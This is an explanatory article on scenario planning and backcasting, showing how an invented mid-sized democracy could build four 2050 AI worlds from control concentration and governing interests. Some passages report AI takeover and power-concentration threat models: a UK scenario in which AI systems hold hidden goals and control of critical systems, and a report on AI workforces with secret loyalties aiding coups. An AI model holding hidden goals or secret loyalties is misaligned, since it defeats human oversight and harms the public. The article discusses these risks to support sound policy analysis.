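# Scenario planning and backcasting for long-range AI futures

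## What scenario planning and backcasting are

Scenario planning and backcasting are methods for making decisions whose results depend on a distant and uncertain future. In scenario planning, a group describes several futures in enough detail to ask how a decision would turn out in each. In backcasting, the group starts from one future it wants, sets a date for it, and works back to what would have to happen first. Military analysts and oil-company planners developed scenario planning between the 1950s and the 1970s. Backcasting came out of energy research in the 1970s and early 1980s. Governments and research institutes have since used scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI), a field whose experts have disagreed even about what is possible.

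### Three questions about the future

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted studies of the future by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. Forecasts address the first question, exploratory scenarios the second, and backcasts the third.

Suppose a mid-sized democracy is setting an AI policy in 2027 that it wants to still make sense in 2050. A forecaster might tell the cabinet that there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that three or fewer companies will run all of the most capable AI systems by 2035, and anyone can check in 2035 whether that happened. A scenario writer would describe one 2050 in which three companies run those systems and another in which hundreds of organisations do, explain how each came about, and ask whether the policy holds up in both. Nobody can score these descriptions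 for accuracy because they aren't predictions. A backcaster would ask the cabinet what it wants to be true in 2050. If it wants every citizen to be able to appeal to a human official against a decision made by an AI system, the next step would be to work out which laws, staff and records must exist in 2045, 2035 and 2028.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that people can later score. A scenario, or world, is a coherent description of one possible future and how it came about, with no claim that it is the likeliest. Backcasting means working back from a described future to the conditions and steps it requires. The date it starts from is the target year, and the conditions at that date are the target state.

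Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) found scholars openly admitting confusion about what a scenario is, and traced the complaint back to 1991. Börjeson and colleagues themselves also use the word for predictions, though they knew that the method's early developers would have objected. The narrower meaning, which excludes predictions, is safer for policy work because a minister who mistakes a scenario for a forecast will prepare for only one future.

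### From nuclear war to the price of oil

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) traces the use of scenarios for planning to the strategist Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. RAND was a research institute that worked for the American defence establishment. Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and so persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much better than others.

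Kahn later ran his own think tank, the Hudson Institute, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener explained the method in *The Year 2000*. The book's discussion of method, Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, describes a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". This is close to backcasting, because the analyst starts with an end point and works out a path to it, though Kahn's end point was often a catastrophe. Kahn and Wiener argued that writing out a sequence forces the analyst to deal with details that abstract discussion skips, and to see how military, economic and psychological factors affect one another. They also conceded that a scenario may not help with the possibilities it leaves out.

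Critics complained that such stories could be misleading if they were too far from reality. Kahn and Wiener replied that scenarios are not tools for prediction, and that the critics could hardly be sure what the future would look like. This reply relies heavily on plausibility, which they admitted is often hard to judge. They also warned against keeping to the most plausible course of events, because history keeps producing sequences of events that nobody would have believed beforehand.

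Companies took an interest in scenario planning when their forecasts began to fail. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes planners at the end of the 1960s who believed their firms had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come. Energy companies, for instance, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts showed those industries growing, and ended up with chronic overcapacity. The forecasts were based on recent economic data and could not account for abrupt political or social change.

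The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had an acute form of this problem. Its planning system, introduced in 1965, looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Yet a study of the year 2000 that Shell commissioned suggested that the oil market would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market, with sudden jumps in price. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew of Kahn's work and tried it out on France, as he describes in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the French state would liberalise its oil regime, to get four futures.

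The first attempt was disappointing because combining two obvious uncertainties produced only obvious, conflicting strategies that managers could not use. A second attempt, four scenarios for the whole company, was consistent and covered a wide range, but top management found it no more useful. Wack noticed that these same managers regularly staked millions of dollars on exploratory drilling without knowing what lay underground. For drilling, though, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock, and ways to spread the risk. With the scenarios, they had only raw uncertainty and no means of judging it.

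In response, Wack began to separate predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive, from what was still uncertain. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that it has fallen also knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and at Benares, further downstream, some days after that. Wack's team then compared each oil producer's reserves with its ability to spend oil money usefully, and found no country that had plenty of both. The states with the most oil would therefore have little reason to pump as much as the world wanted to buy.

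In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. The scenarios in the first family assumed an oil supply disruption around 1975 and differed in how the world responded. Those in the second assumed there would be enough energy, to show how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of these scenarios, which the team called the "three miracles", required huge finds in every oil province at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that might require spare capacity.

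The shock came in the autumn of 1973. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide from a consultancy that later taught the method, credits the scenarios with letting Shell anticipate the Arab oil embargo. Wack is more modest, writing that his team had the timing wrong by about two years and that, in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. He was also describing his own work, more than a decade later.

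The part of Shell's scenario exercise that made its name was a forecast, although according to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning as Shell practised it was never really about predicting the future. By 1973 Wack's team had concluded, from careful study of who wanted what, that the disruption was certain. They built scenarios around what the forecast could not settle, which was the disruption's date, its size and how people would react. They even wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock was delayed by five and by fifteen years, to estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

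### How two axes became the standard

*A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) records that Peter Schwartz succeeded Wack at Shell. Schwartz later co-founded Global Business Network, the consultancy behind Scearce and Fulton's guide. From the late 1980s, the consultancy turned scenario work into a procedure and taught it in public courses. FoAM's short practical guide, *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, traces the procedure to Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View*.

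The central tool is a two-axis matrix. Participants list the forces that could affect their decision and rank them by importance and uncertainty. Forces that matter greatly and could plausibly go either way are called critical uncertainties. Participants choose two of these as axes, each running between two plausible extremes, and cross them to get four cells. Scearce and Fulton's example crosses the size of government with the strength of the economy. Bigger government and a strong economy might bring a solid safety net and a narrower income gap, while smaller government and a weak economy might lead to crumbling services, or to local invention driven by need.

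On paper, this method is much like the French exercise that Wack found useless. Berrett-Koehler's *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates Wack's matrix to 1968 and notes that no surviving papers show why he picked those two variables. Global Business Network kept his distinction between predetermined and uncertain elements, and added the ranking beforehand and a test of strategy afterwards. A given workshop may or may not do these steps properly. FoAM, which uses the method and likes it for complex and urgent questions, finds the resulting scenarios evocative but not very surprising, closer to caricatures of the present than to new futures. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, report that researchers call the matrix the "standard" approach, but show that practitioners who share a tradition still interpret it quite differently.

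By then people were also using scenarios outside business. In South Africa in 1991, activists, politicians, trade unionists and business leaders wrote four stories about how the negotiations to end apartheid might turn out. In one, called Icarus, a new government spent so much that the economy crashed. In another, Flight of the Flamingos, the old government, the African National Congress and their supporters rose slowly together. Scearce and Fulton believe the stories gave the country a common language for public debate, which is closer to what a democracy needs than helping one company choose its investments.

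### Where backcasting came from

Backcasting also came out of the oil shocks of the 1970s. Wack objected to forecasts because trends break, and energy researchers added that people can decide to break them. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, set out "soft" energy paths, which relied on efficiency and renewable sources. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) explains that researchers in studies of this kind took a future that experts thought desirable and asked whether it was feasible and what policies and resources it would require. Extrapolating from the present tends to miss a desirable future, because it is often not the most likely one.

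John Robinson, working in Canada, named the method in 1982 and credited Lovins with the idea. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) restated it as a step-by-step procedure for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The general idea of planning from a goal was older. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) mentions "normative forecasting", which writers in the 1960s recommended for setting technological goals and illustrated with the Apollo space programme.

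Damsø and colleagues also carried out a backcast for the Danish region of Zealand, with the target of supplying all its energy from renewable sources inside the region by 2050. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008 and would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention, but the local renewable resources they could quantify came to only 129, so building wind farms and biogas plants would not be enough. Efficiency measures could reduce demand to 75 petajoules, and the backcast showed that the target could not be met without them. The region had little formal power over energy, and the plan depended on municipalities, utilities and state agencies to carry it out.

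### Deep uncertainty, and why AI counts as a case

Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. Wack's drilling decisions were not deeply uncertain because, although nobody knew what the drill would find, geologists shared a theory and a record of similar wells.

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop at which 13 specialists tried to draw up a roadmap from the AI of the day to human-level AI. They could agree on little beyond a loose set of milestones, and each tended to favour a route that matched their own research. Ten years later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice still saw no consensus on whether human-level AI was possible, and they proposed scenario methods as a better way to map the routes.

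A workshop of 13 people is weak evidence, and AI has changed enormously since 2009. The stronger reason for treating AI as deeply uncertain is that its effects on a country by 2050 will depend on laws, wars, prices and elections as well as on what the systems can do, and many of the people whose choices matter have not yet made them. Governments can and should still use ordinary forecasting for some questions about AI, such as next year's demand for electricity from data centres.

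### The procedure and the example

Scenario planning and backcasting can be used separately, but each provides something the other lacks. Scenarios mostly describe what decision-makers cannot control, and leave open what they should aim for. Backcasting supplies the aim, but Wilson and colleagues say it does not address uncertainty and is often only weakly linked to present policy. A full exercise combining the two proceeds as follows.

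1. State the focal question, which is the decision the exercise should inform, and choose the year to look ahead to.
2. List the forces that could change the answer, and separate the predetermined ones from the uncertain ones.
3. Choose two critical uncertainties and state each as an axis.
4. Cross the axes and develop each of the four cells into a world, with a history that starts today.
5. Stress-test the candidate policies by asking how each would perform in each world.
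6. Name indicators, observable facts that would show which world is approaching.
7. Describe the target state for the target year.
8. Work back from it to the conditions and steps it requires, until some of them fall due now.
9. Check those steps against the four worlds, and revise the plan as the indicators come in.

The first six steps follow Scearce and Fulton's guide fairly closely, and the next two condense the backcasting literature. The worlds come before the target because, as Scearce and Fulton observe, people who start from what they control tend to miss changes from outside.

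The mid-sized democracy used as the example throughout is invented, and so are its numbers. It has 20 million people, good universities and a competent civil service, but no company that trains the most capable AI models. Its hospitals, banks and ministries rent access to models from foreign firms. In 2027 its parliament must decide how to divide a limited budget between its own computing capacity, staff for a regulator, and contracts with the foreign firms. Like the Danish region, it can choose its aims freely but controls only some of the factors those aims depend on.

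Its horizon is 2050, 23 years after the decision. That is near the short end of the range Robinson had in mind for backcasting, but more than twice the five to ten years that Scearce and Fulton say is usual for an organisation's scenarios. They advise an even shorter span where technology changes quickly.

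## Choosing the question, the year and the two axes

The opening steps limit what the later ones can achieve. A group that starts with a vague question can't use the four worlds to choose between policies, and if the two axes overlap, only two of those worlds will be distinct.

### The focal question

A useful focal question names a decision, who has to make it, and the options. "What will AI do to our country?" is a poor one because a cabinet couldn't work out what to do from any answer to it. For the invented democracy, a better question might be how parliament should divide its 2027 AI budget between public computing capacity, a regulator's staff and contracts with foreign firms, given that the country will live with the results until 2050. *The Futures Toolkit*, a handbook for British policymakers, puts this "scoping question" before all its tools.

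The question's wording should leave the answer open. A group that asks how to build national computing capacity by 2050 has already assumed that the capacity is worth funding. That question is suitable for a backcast once parliament has decided it wants the capacity.

RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health, adds that scenarios need a geographical scale. The invented parliament's decision is national, but foreign firms and governments will determine most of what it depends on, so its scenarios have to be global. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise presents global scenarios for British policymakers.

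### How far ahead to look

The horizon should depend on how long the decision will be binding. Suppose the chips parliament buys last five years, its contracts run for seven, and the law founding the regulator stands for 25 (all invented figures). If parliament were only buying chips, it would only need to look ahead to 2032. The regulator and the habit of depending on foreign suppliers are the reasons to look as far as 2050.

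Planners often pick a round year without such a reason. *Advancing a Responsible Future Quantum Internet* (van der Enden, Profitiliotis and Croese, 2025) describes Dutch workshops set in 2050, which the organisers chose as a symbol of the long term. A symbolic year does little harm when the aim is to get people imagining, but a budget needs a date that someone can defend.

Even a well-chosen date leaves open how capable AI will be by then. The natural marker of capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

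The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and asked when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

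The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, gave 2047. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40%. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it suggests that the panel thinks AGI is somewhat less likely than not to arrive by 2050.

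The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

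The difference in capability thresholds doesn't explain this gap, because the group with the earlier dates has, if anything, the harder milestone. Outperforming top experts at nearly everything is a higher bar than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional at most things. Some of the gap does come from the forecasting conditions, since the institute's definition includes a cost limit and its panel was forecasting what will actually happen, including any slowdowns. The panel also answered about six months before the evidence that led the AI Futures forecasters to revise their dates.

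That evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, such a figure had a chance of under 4% in the most aggressive version of their own model. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

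*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the same researchers had already moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. By August, the AI Futures Project had changed its dates only slightly and had made explicit that they assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

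The panel's 2050 may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. In the institute's own survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR had already recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Still, underestimating near-term progress on software tests is weak evidence about when AI will surpass professionals in every office occupation. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, also points to a large survey in which experts' answers changed with the phrasing of the question, making even the average unreliable.

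A cabinet can't resolve this dispute and shouldn't try. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or fails when events take longer. For the invented democracy, this means that the description of each world must include what AI can do in 2050 and when it gained those abilities. By 2050, AGI could be more than 20 years old and have remade the economy twice, or it could still not have arrived. It also makes sense to describe each world in 2030 and 2035, because if the AI Futures forecasters are right, the most important events will happen while the first budget is still being spent.

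Scenarios also go out of date well before their target year. In 2023 the Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios for 2030. It published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026 with a new edition that entirely rewrote both the scenarios and the evidence base. In the meantime, ChatGPT had grown from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

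The list of uncertainties held up much better than the scenarios. When the office reviewed its five critical uncertainties, it broadly kept them, but split one in two and renamed several. A country planning for 2050 should therefore expect to rewrite its scenarios every few years but keep its axes for longer, which is a good reason to spend time choosing the axes.

### Listing and ranking the drivers

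A driver is any force that could change the answer to the focal question. Planners collect as many as they can before judging any, and usually use a checklist, because AI specialists will otherwise list mostly facts about AI. RIVM suggests one called DESTEP, which covers demographic, economic, social, technological, ecological and political forces. The quantum workshops gathered nearly 200 signals of change and grouped them into 14 themes. Even so, van der Enden and colleagues later recommended bringing in more people from industry and paying more attention to other technologies, including AI.

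The group then separates what is settled from what is open. Everyone who will be over 23 in 2050 is already alive in 2027, so the group can calculate much of the invented democracy's future age structure and include the same ageing population in every scenario. It can also treat as settled that AI will be more capable than in 2027, but how much more capable is open.

The planners also need to remove anything they control themselves. Convergence Analysis points out that a fixed condition for one actor may be a lever for another. The export rules for advanced chips are a lever for Washington and a fixed condition for a country that buys them. The size of the invented country's regulator is a lever for its parliament, so it belongs among the policies under test. If the planners wrote a strong regulator into one of the worlds, hiring more regulators would look good there only because they had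 assumed it. For the same reason, the British scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government.

Participants now score each remaining driver from 1 to 5 for importance to the focal question and for uncertainty. The scores below are illustrative.

| Driver | Importance | Uncertainty | What the planners do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing population | 3 | 1 | Write it into every world |
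| AI more capable than in 2027 | 5 | 1 | Write it into every world |
| Speed of growth in AI capability | 5 | 5 | Consider as an axis |
| Control concentration | 5 | 4 | Consider as an axis |
| Governing interests | 5 | 4 | Consider as an axis |
| Cooperation between states on AI | 4 | 4 | Consider as an axis |
| Jobs lost to AI | 4 | 4 | Consider as an axis |
| Price of electricity | 3 | 3 | Use as detail within the worlds |

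Some groups multiply each driver's scores for importance and uncertainty, which can mislead. A driver that scores 5 for importance and 2 for uncertainty gets 10 and ranks above one that scores 3 on both, although the first driver's outcome is nearly settled. Ranking drivers by the lower of their two scores avoids this, since an axis needs to be both important and uncertain.

Uncertainty is also hard to score because it has two sources: each person's own doubt and the disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the panel that produced the 2050 median, found that each source accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts. A workshop that only asks people how unsure they are will miss the disagreement. If ten participants are certain that control over AI will concentrate and ten are certain that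 it will disperse, all 20 will give the driver a 1 for uncertainty, although the group is as divided as it could be. It is better to have participants write down privately what they expect, and then to look at both the spread of their answers and their confidence.

### Four tests for a pair of axes

*Scenario Building*, a short account of the matrix from the French foresight group Futuribles, simply pairs the two drivers that rank highest. The ranking is a good start, but it considers drivers one at a time and can't show whether two of them belong together. A pair should also pass four tests:

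1. Each axis matters to the decision.
2. Both ends of each axis are plausible.
3. Each axis describes a cause and does not pass a verdict on the outcome.
4. The two axes can vary independently.

To check whether an axis matters, the cabinet can suppose it knows where on the axis the world will be in 2050 and ask how it would set its budget. If three foreign firms will control all the best systems, it might spend more on its own computing capacity. If hundreds of suppliers will compete for its business, it might rent capacity instead and spend the savings elsewhere. If it would choose the same budget in both cases, the axis is useless for this question.

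Plausibility limits how far apart the ends of an axis can be. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty* advises treating each critical uncertainty as a continuum, and planners are tempted to exaggerate the ends for dramatic contrast. The Government Office for Science was more careful. Some malicious use of AI continues even at the safest end of its security axis, because the office thinks preventing all of it is impossible, and AI is still in widespread use at the lowest end of its adoption axis. However, it defined both ends relative to the present, so the same score can mean something different in the next edition. An exercise that runs to 2050 and is likely to be revised several times should use definitions that stay fixed between editions.

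The rule about causes and verdicts excludes axes such as "AI goes well" and "AI goes badly", because every policy looks fine in a world already declared good and inadequate in one declared a disaster. FoAM illustrates its continuum with happiness, running from "an ocean of tears" to "all smiles". The example explains the idea well, but happiness would be a poor axis for a government because policy is supposed to produce it. Using jobs lost to AI as an axis in the invented democracy raises a milder form of the same problem. Job losses depend heavily on how capable AI is, who sells it and what they sell it for, so they work better as a consequence that each world's author has to explain.

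Independence is the easiest test to skip, because two related drivers can both rank highly. van der Enden and colleagues say the axes must be uncorrelated. When the British office revised its list, it separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their work. It also moved constraints on computing power and data into its capability axis, because they were more directly connected to capability.

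Capability growth ranks highest in the table and passes most of these tests, so leaving it out of the matrix needs justifying. Korinek, in work that Convergence Analysis summarises, used it as his only axis, with three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. An exercise on employment or defence might well do the same. But the invented parliament is choosing between owning, regulating and renting, and its choice depends most directly on how many suppliers there are and how they treat a customer with little power. Leaving capability out is still debatable because very capable AI raises the stakes in every world, which is another reason why each world's description has to include its level of capability.

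### Testing independence with numbers

Two axes are independent if learning where the world is on one of them tells you nothing about where it is on the other. Planners can check this with some rough probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that control is concentrated in 2050, *a* the chance that governing interests are narrow if control is concentrated, and *b* the chance that they are narrow if control is dispersed. The four cells then have these probabilities:

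- concentrated-narrow: *p* × *a*
- concentrated-broad: *p* × (1 − *a*)
- dispersed-narrow: (1 − *p*) × *b*
- dispersed-broad: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

The axes are independent exactly when *a* equals *b*. The table works through four invented cases.

| Case | Concentrated-narrow | Concentrated-broad | Dispersed-narrow | Dispersed-broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on both axes, independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
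| Narrow interests 90% likely under concentrated control, 10% under dispersed | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Narrow interests 65% likely under concentrated control, 35% under dispersed | 32.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Concentrated control 80% likely, even odds on interests, independent | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

In the case with 90% and 10%, two cells hold 90% of the probability, so someone who knew only how concentrated control was could guess the governing interests correctly nine times out of ten. The exercise in effect has one axis, running from a few actors who serve themselves to many actors who serve everyone. If a policy does well at one end and badly at the other, the planners can't tell whether the number of actors or their priorities made the difference, so they don't know which to watch.

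The axes are also correlated in the case with 65% and 35%, but the correlation is tolerable because all four cells are probable enough to be worth a proper history. When the odds on each axis are even, the correlation coefficient is the difference between *a* and *b*, which is 0.8 in the worse case and 0.3 in the milder one. The last row shows that the axes can be independent even when the cells are unequal. In that row, control is very likely to be concentrated, but knowing that it is doesn't help predict whose interests count.

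These numbers are only a check on the axes. There are no past cases from which to estimate *a* and *b*, so the planners have to ask each participant for both and compare the answers. If most people's two figures are more than about 50 points apart, the group should look for another axis, though that cutoff is also a judgement. A cell with 5% can still be worth writing up if a mistake there would be ruinous, or if a government could make it more likely, but the group should include it knowingly, not just to fill the grid.

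Independent axes may still interact in their effects. Convergence Analysis gives the example of when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe. A later arrival might be better in general, but an early one might be better if safety turned out to be easy. The test for independence concerns how the two factors occur rather than their combined effects, and such interactions are the reason for crossing the axes.

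### Defining control concentration

Control concentration is how few actors can decide what the most capable AI systems are built for and do. Two careful people could apply this definition to the same world and disagree. Hua and Belfield, whose study of European competition law is also reviewed by Convergence Analysis, offer a countable measure, the number of companies or states that develop and deploy AI with comparable levels of capability.

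Two people scoring the year 2050 could start by listing every system that can do at least 90% of what the best system can do on an agreed set of tasks. For each system, they name the actor that can decide, without anyone else's consent, what it is trained to do or who may use it. Companies under common ownership count as one actor. A government counts if it can order particular uses, in which case it replaces the companies it commands, but not if it only sets general rules. If a system is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, they count every organisation with the hardware to adapt and run it. The world is concentrated if they count five actors or fewer, and dispersed if they count 20 or more. All these thresholds are illustrative, and a world can fall between concentrated and dispersed.

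The Government Office for Science has an axis that covers similar ground but is harder to use for scoring. Its low end combines a few dominant companies and countries, closed systems that far outperform open ones, and high costs that limit public access. That suits a broad briefing, but a scorer wouldn't know where to put a world in which three companies sold excellent AI cheaply to everyone. Price and access also bear on whose interests the suppliers serve, so including them in control would make the two axes correlated by definition.

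Counting actors also assumes that somebody is in control. In the British scenario called Take-Off, AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems. No point on this axis describes a world in which AI systems have taken full control, so the planners would have to treat that world as a separate case.

### Defining governing interests

The governing interests axis describes whom decisions about those systems serve, from a narrow group to nearly everyone. It is more likely than the other axis to be mistaken for a judgment of how good a future is, because "broad" sounds like "good". Scorers can avoid this by rating only the decisions and ignoring how things turned out.

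The two scorers take the ten most consequential decisions of the year about the systems on their list, such as what to charge, whom to refuse, what to do with users' data, and whether to release a system with a known danger. For each, they ask whether the deciders chose an option that favoured most of the people affected, or one that favoured themselves and their allies at those people's expense. They judge by the alternatives available and what the deciders could have known. The world is narrow if seven or more decisions favoured the deciders, and broad if seven or more favoured most of the people affected. These thresholds are also invented. A broad world can still be poor or unlucky, because well-meant decisions can fail.

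Motive doesn't affect the score. If competition forces a company to cut its prices, the cut still serves its customers. The people affected include those in countries that only rent the systems, so a superpower that served its own citizens well by overcharging everyone else would score as narrow. This matters a great deal to the invented democracy, whose hospitals and ministries would be among those overcharged.

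Defining broad interests by institutions, for instance by whether the public can veto decisions or vote the deciders out, would make the axes overlap again because a public with a veto shares control, although it would be easier. Before using either definition, the planners can have two people separately score the same 20 short descriptions of imagined worlds. The wording needs more work wherever their scores differ.

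### Whether control and interests are independent

The best argument against treating the two axes as independent is that a small group with little competition can keep the gains for itself. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, and a large share of the gains to go to the leading firms, their investors and those who control key inputs. In its Transformation Economy scenario, access to advanced AI is concentrated and profits flow largely overseas. In its Open Frontier scenario, by contrast, many companies and nations compete, prices stay affordable and economic opportunities are broad.

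The two factors may also share a cause. In Take-Off, very fast progress leaves the United States controlling access to the leading systems while a race with China pushes safety aside. Speed produces both concentrated control and self-serving decisions, even if neither would have caused the other. This link will matter more if the AI Futures forecasters' dates are right than if the later dates of the institute's panel are.

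However, concentrated control can serve broad interests. A central bank, for example, is one body with a duty to a whole economy, and a national health service may be the only large buyer of medicines in its country. Dispersed control can also go with narrow interests. A thousand fishing boats, each serving its owner, can deplete a fishery. Similarly, in Open Frontier, the openness that lowers prices also enables widespread malicious use.

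None of this evidence measures the correlation. The British scenarios are informed guesses shaped to be coherent, so their authors may have introduced any link between concentration and private gain themselves. The examples from banking and fishing show that the less obvious combinations can happen, but not how often they would happen with AI. It seems most reasonable to assume a moderate correlation, closer to the invented case with 65% and 35% than to the one with 90% and 10%. The two axes can therefore be used together, provided that the scenario writers explain why a few powerful actors kept serving everyone in the concentrated-broad world, and why so many competitors failed to in the dispersed-narrow one.

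## Deriving four worlds from control and interests

Crossing control concentration with governing interests gives four cells. Each cell specifies only how many actors control the most capable AI systems and whose interests their decisions serve. To turn a cell into a world, a writer has to say who those actors are, what keeps them in power, who gains, how this situation arose after 2027 and what could end it. The worlds below belong to the invented democracy's exercise, and all their events and numbers are illustrative.

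In all four worlds, the population ages and AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, arrives in 2036. That date falls between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the institute's own median of 2050. AI does most routine office work under supervision in 2030 and can run months-long projects in 2035. Because these dates are fixed, any difference between the worlds comes from control and interests. The histories also leave out anything the invented country's parliament might do.

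| World | Actors in control in 2050 | Major decisions, out of ten, that favoured most of the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated-narrow | 3 | 2 |
| Concentrated-broad | 2 | 8 |
| Dispersed-narrow | 200 | 3 |
| Dispersed-broad | 60 | 8 |

### Concentrated-narrow

In 2050 two companies and the government of one great power control every AI system near the frontier. The companies' founders hold most of the voting shares, and the government commands the laboratories on its own territory. All three organizations stay ahead because their AI systems do the research for the next generation, and because they buy most of the world's advanced chips years in advance. Nobody inside can easily stop them, since AI systems now do the work of the engineers and officials who might once have refused an order.

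Shareholders, senior officials and their allies take most of the gains. Everyone else benefits from the technology but pays almost as much for it as it is worth to them. For example, AI saves hospitals in the invented democracy $10 billion a year, and the suppliers charge $9 billion for it.

In this world, training a leading model is so expensive by 2030 that only six organisations can afford it. Two of them merge, and by 2034 automated research has left the slower ones more than a year behind. Governments that had planned to break up the leaders now depend on them for defence and drop their cases. Prices stay low until 2039 and then rise, after most customers have let go of the staff who could do the work without AI.

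Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, describe a more violent route to a similar world. They worry that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, that AI systems could have secret loyalties, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, persuasion and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. Overcharging customers who can't leave is enough to make the invented world narrow, even without a coup.

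Some of the remedies in *AI-enabled coups* would also destabilise this world. The paper recommends that AI projects share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy from several independent suppliers. Less peaceful endings are possible too. The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios for a world with AGI. In one of them, Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it is falling permanently behind the United States and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

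### Concentrated-broad

An international agency runs the most capable system in 2050, and one private company runs the only comparable system. The agency's member states set its general rules, but none can order a particular use of the system, so the agency counts as one actor. It sells access to every country at the same published price, which limits what the company can charge.

The agency is founded in response to an accident in 2032, when a faulty AI system shuts down payments and power in 11 countries for nine days. The leading states propose a joint laboratory, but they need help from the smaller countries that make chip-production machines and materials. Pavel and colleagues point out that even the United States doesn't control this supply chain alone. The smaller countries demand equal prices and a charter that forbids the agency from making a profit. In return, they agree to supply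 only the agency and one licensed company.

These terms explain why the agency keeps serving people who have no say in it. Its managers can't keep any surplus, so they gain nothing by overcharging, and the suppliers could stop sending parts if the managers broke the charter. That threat doesn't count as a share of control, because it doesn't let the suppliers decide what the agency trains its system to do or who may use it. Most people gain, but researchers whose projects the agency turns down lose, as do governments that wanted their own military systems.

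The nearest published scenario is the Corked Bottle, in which Pavel and colleagues imagine a treaty after a similar accident, with international monitoring of data centres. That arrangement could break because monitoring is patchy and the United States and China both continue development in secret, each suspecting the other of doing the same. The invented agency is also vulnerable because its customers have almost nowhere else to go. If new managers found a way round the charter, the world would become concentrated-narrow without any change in the number of actors.

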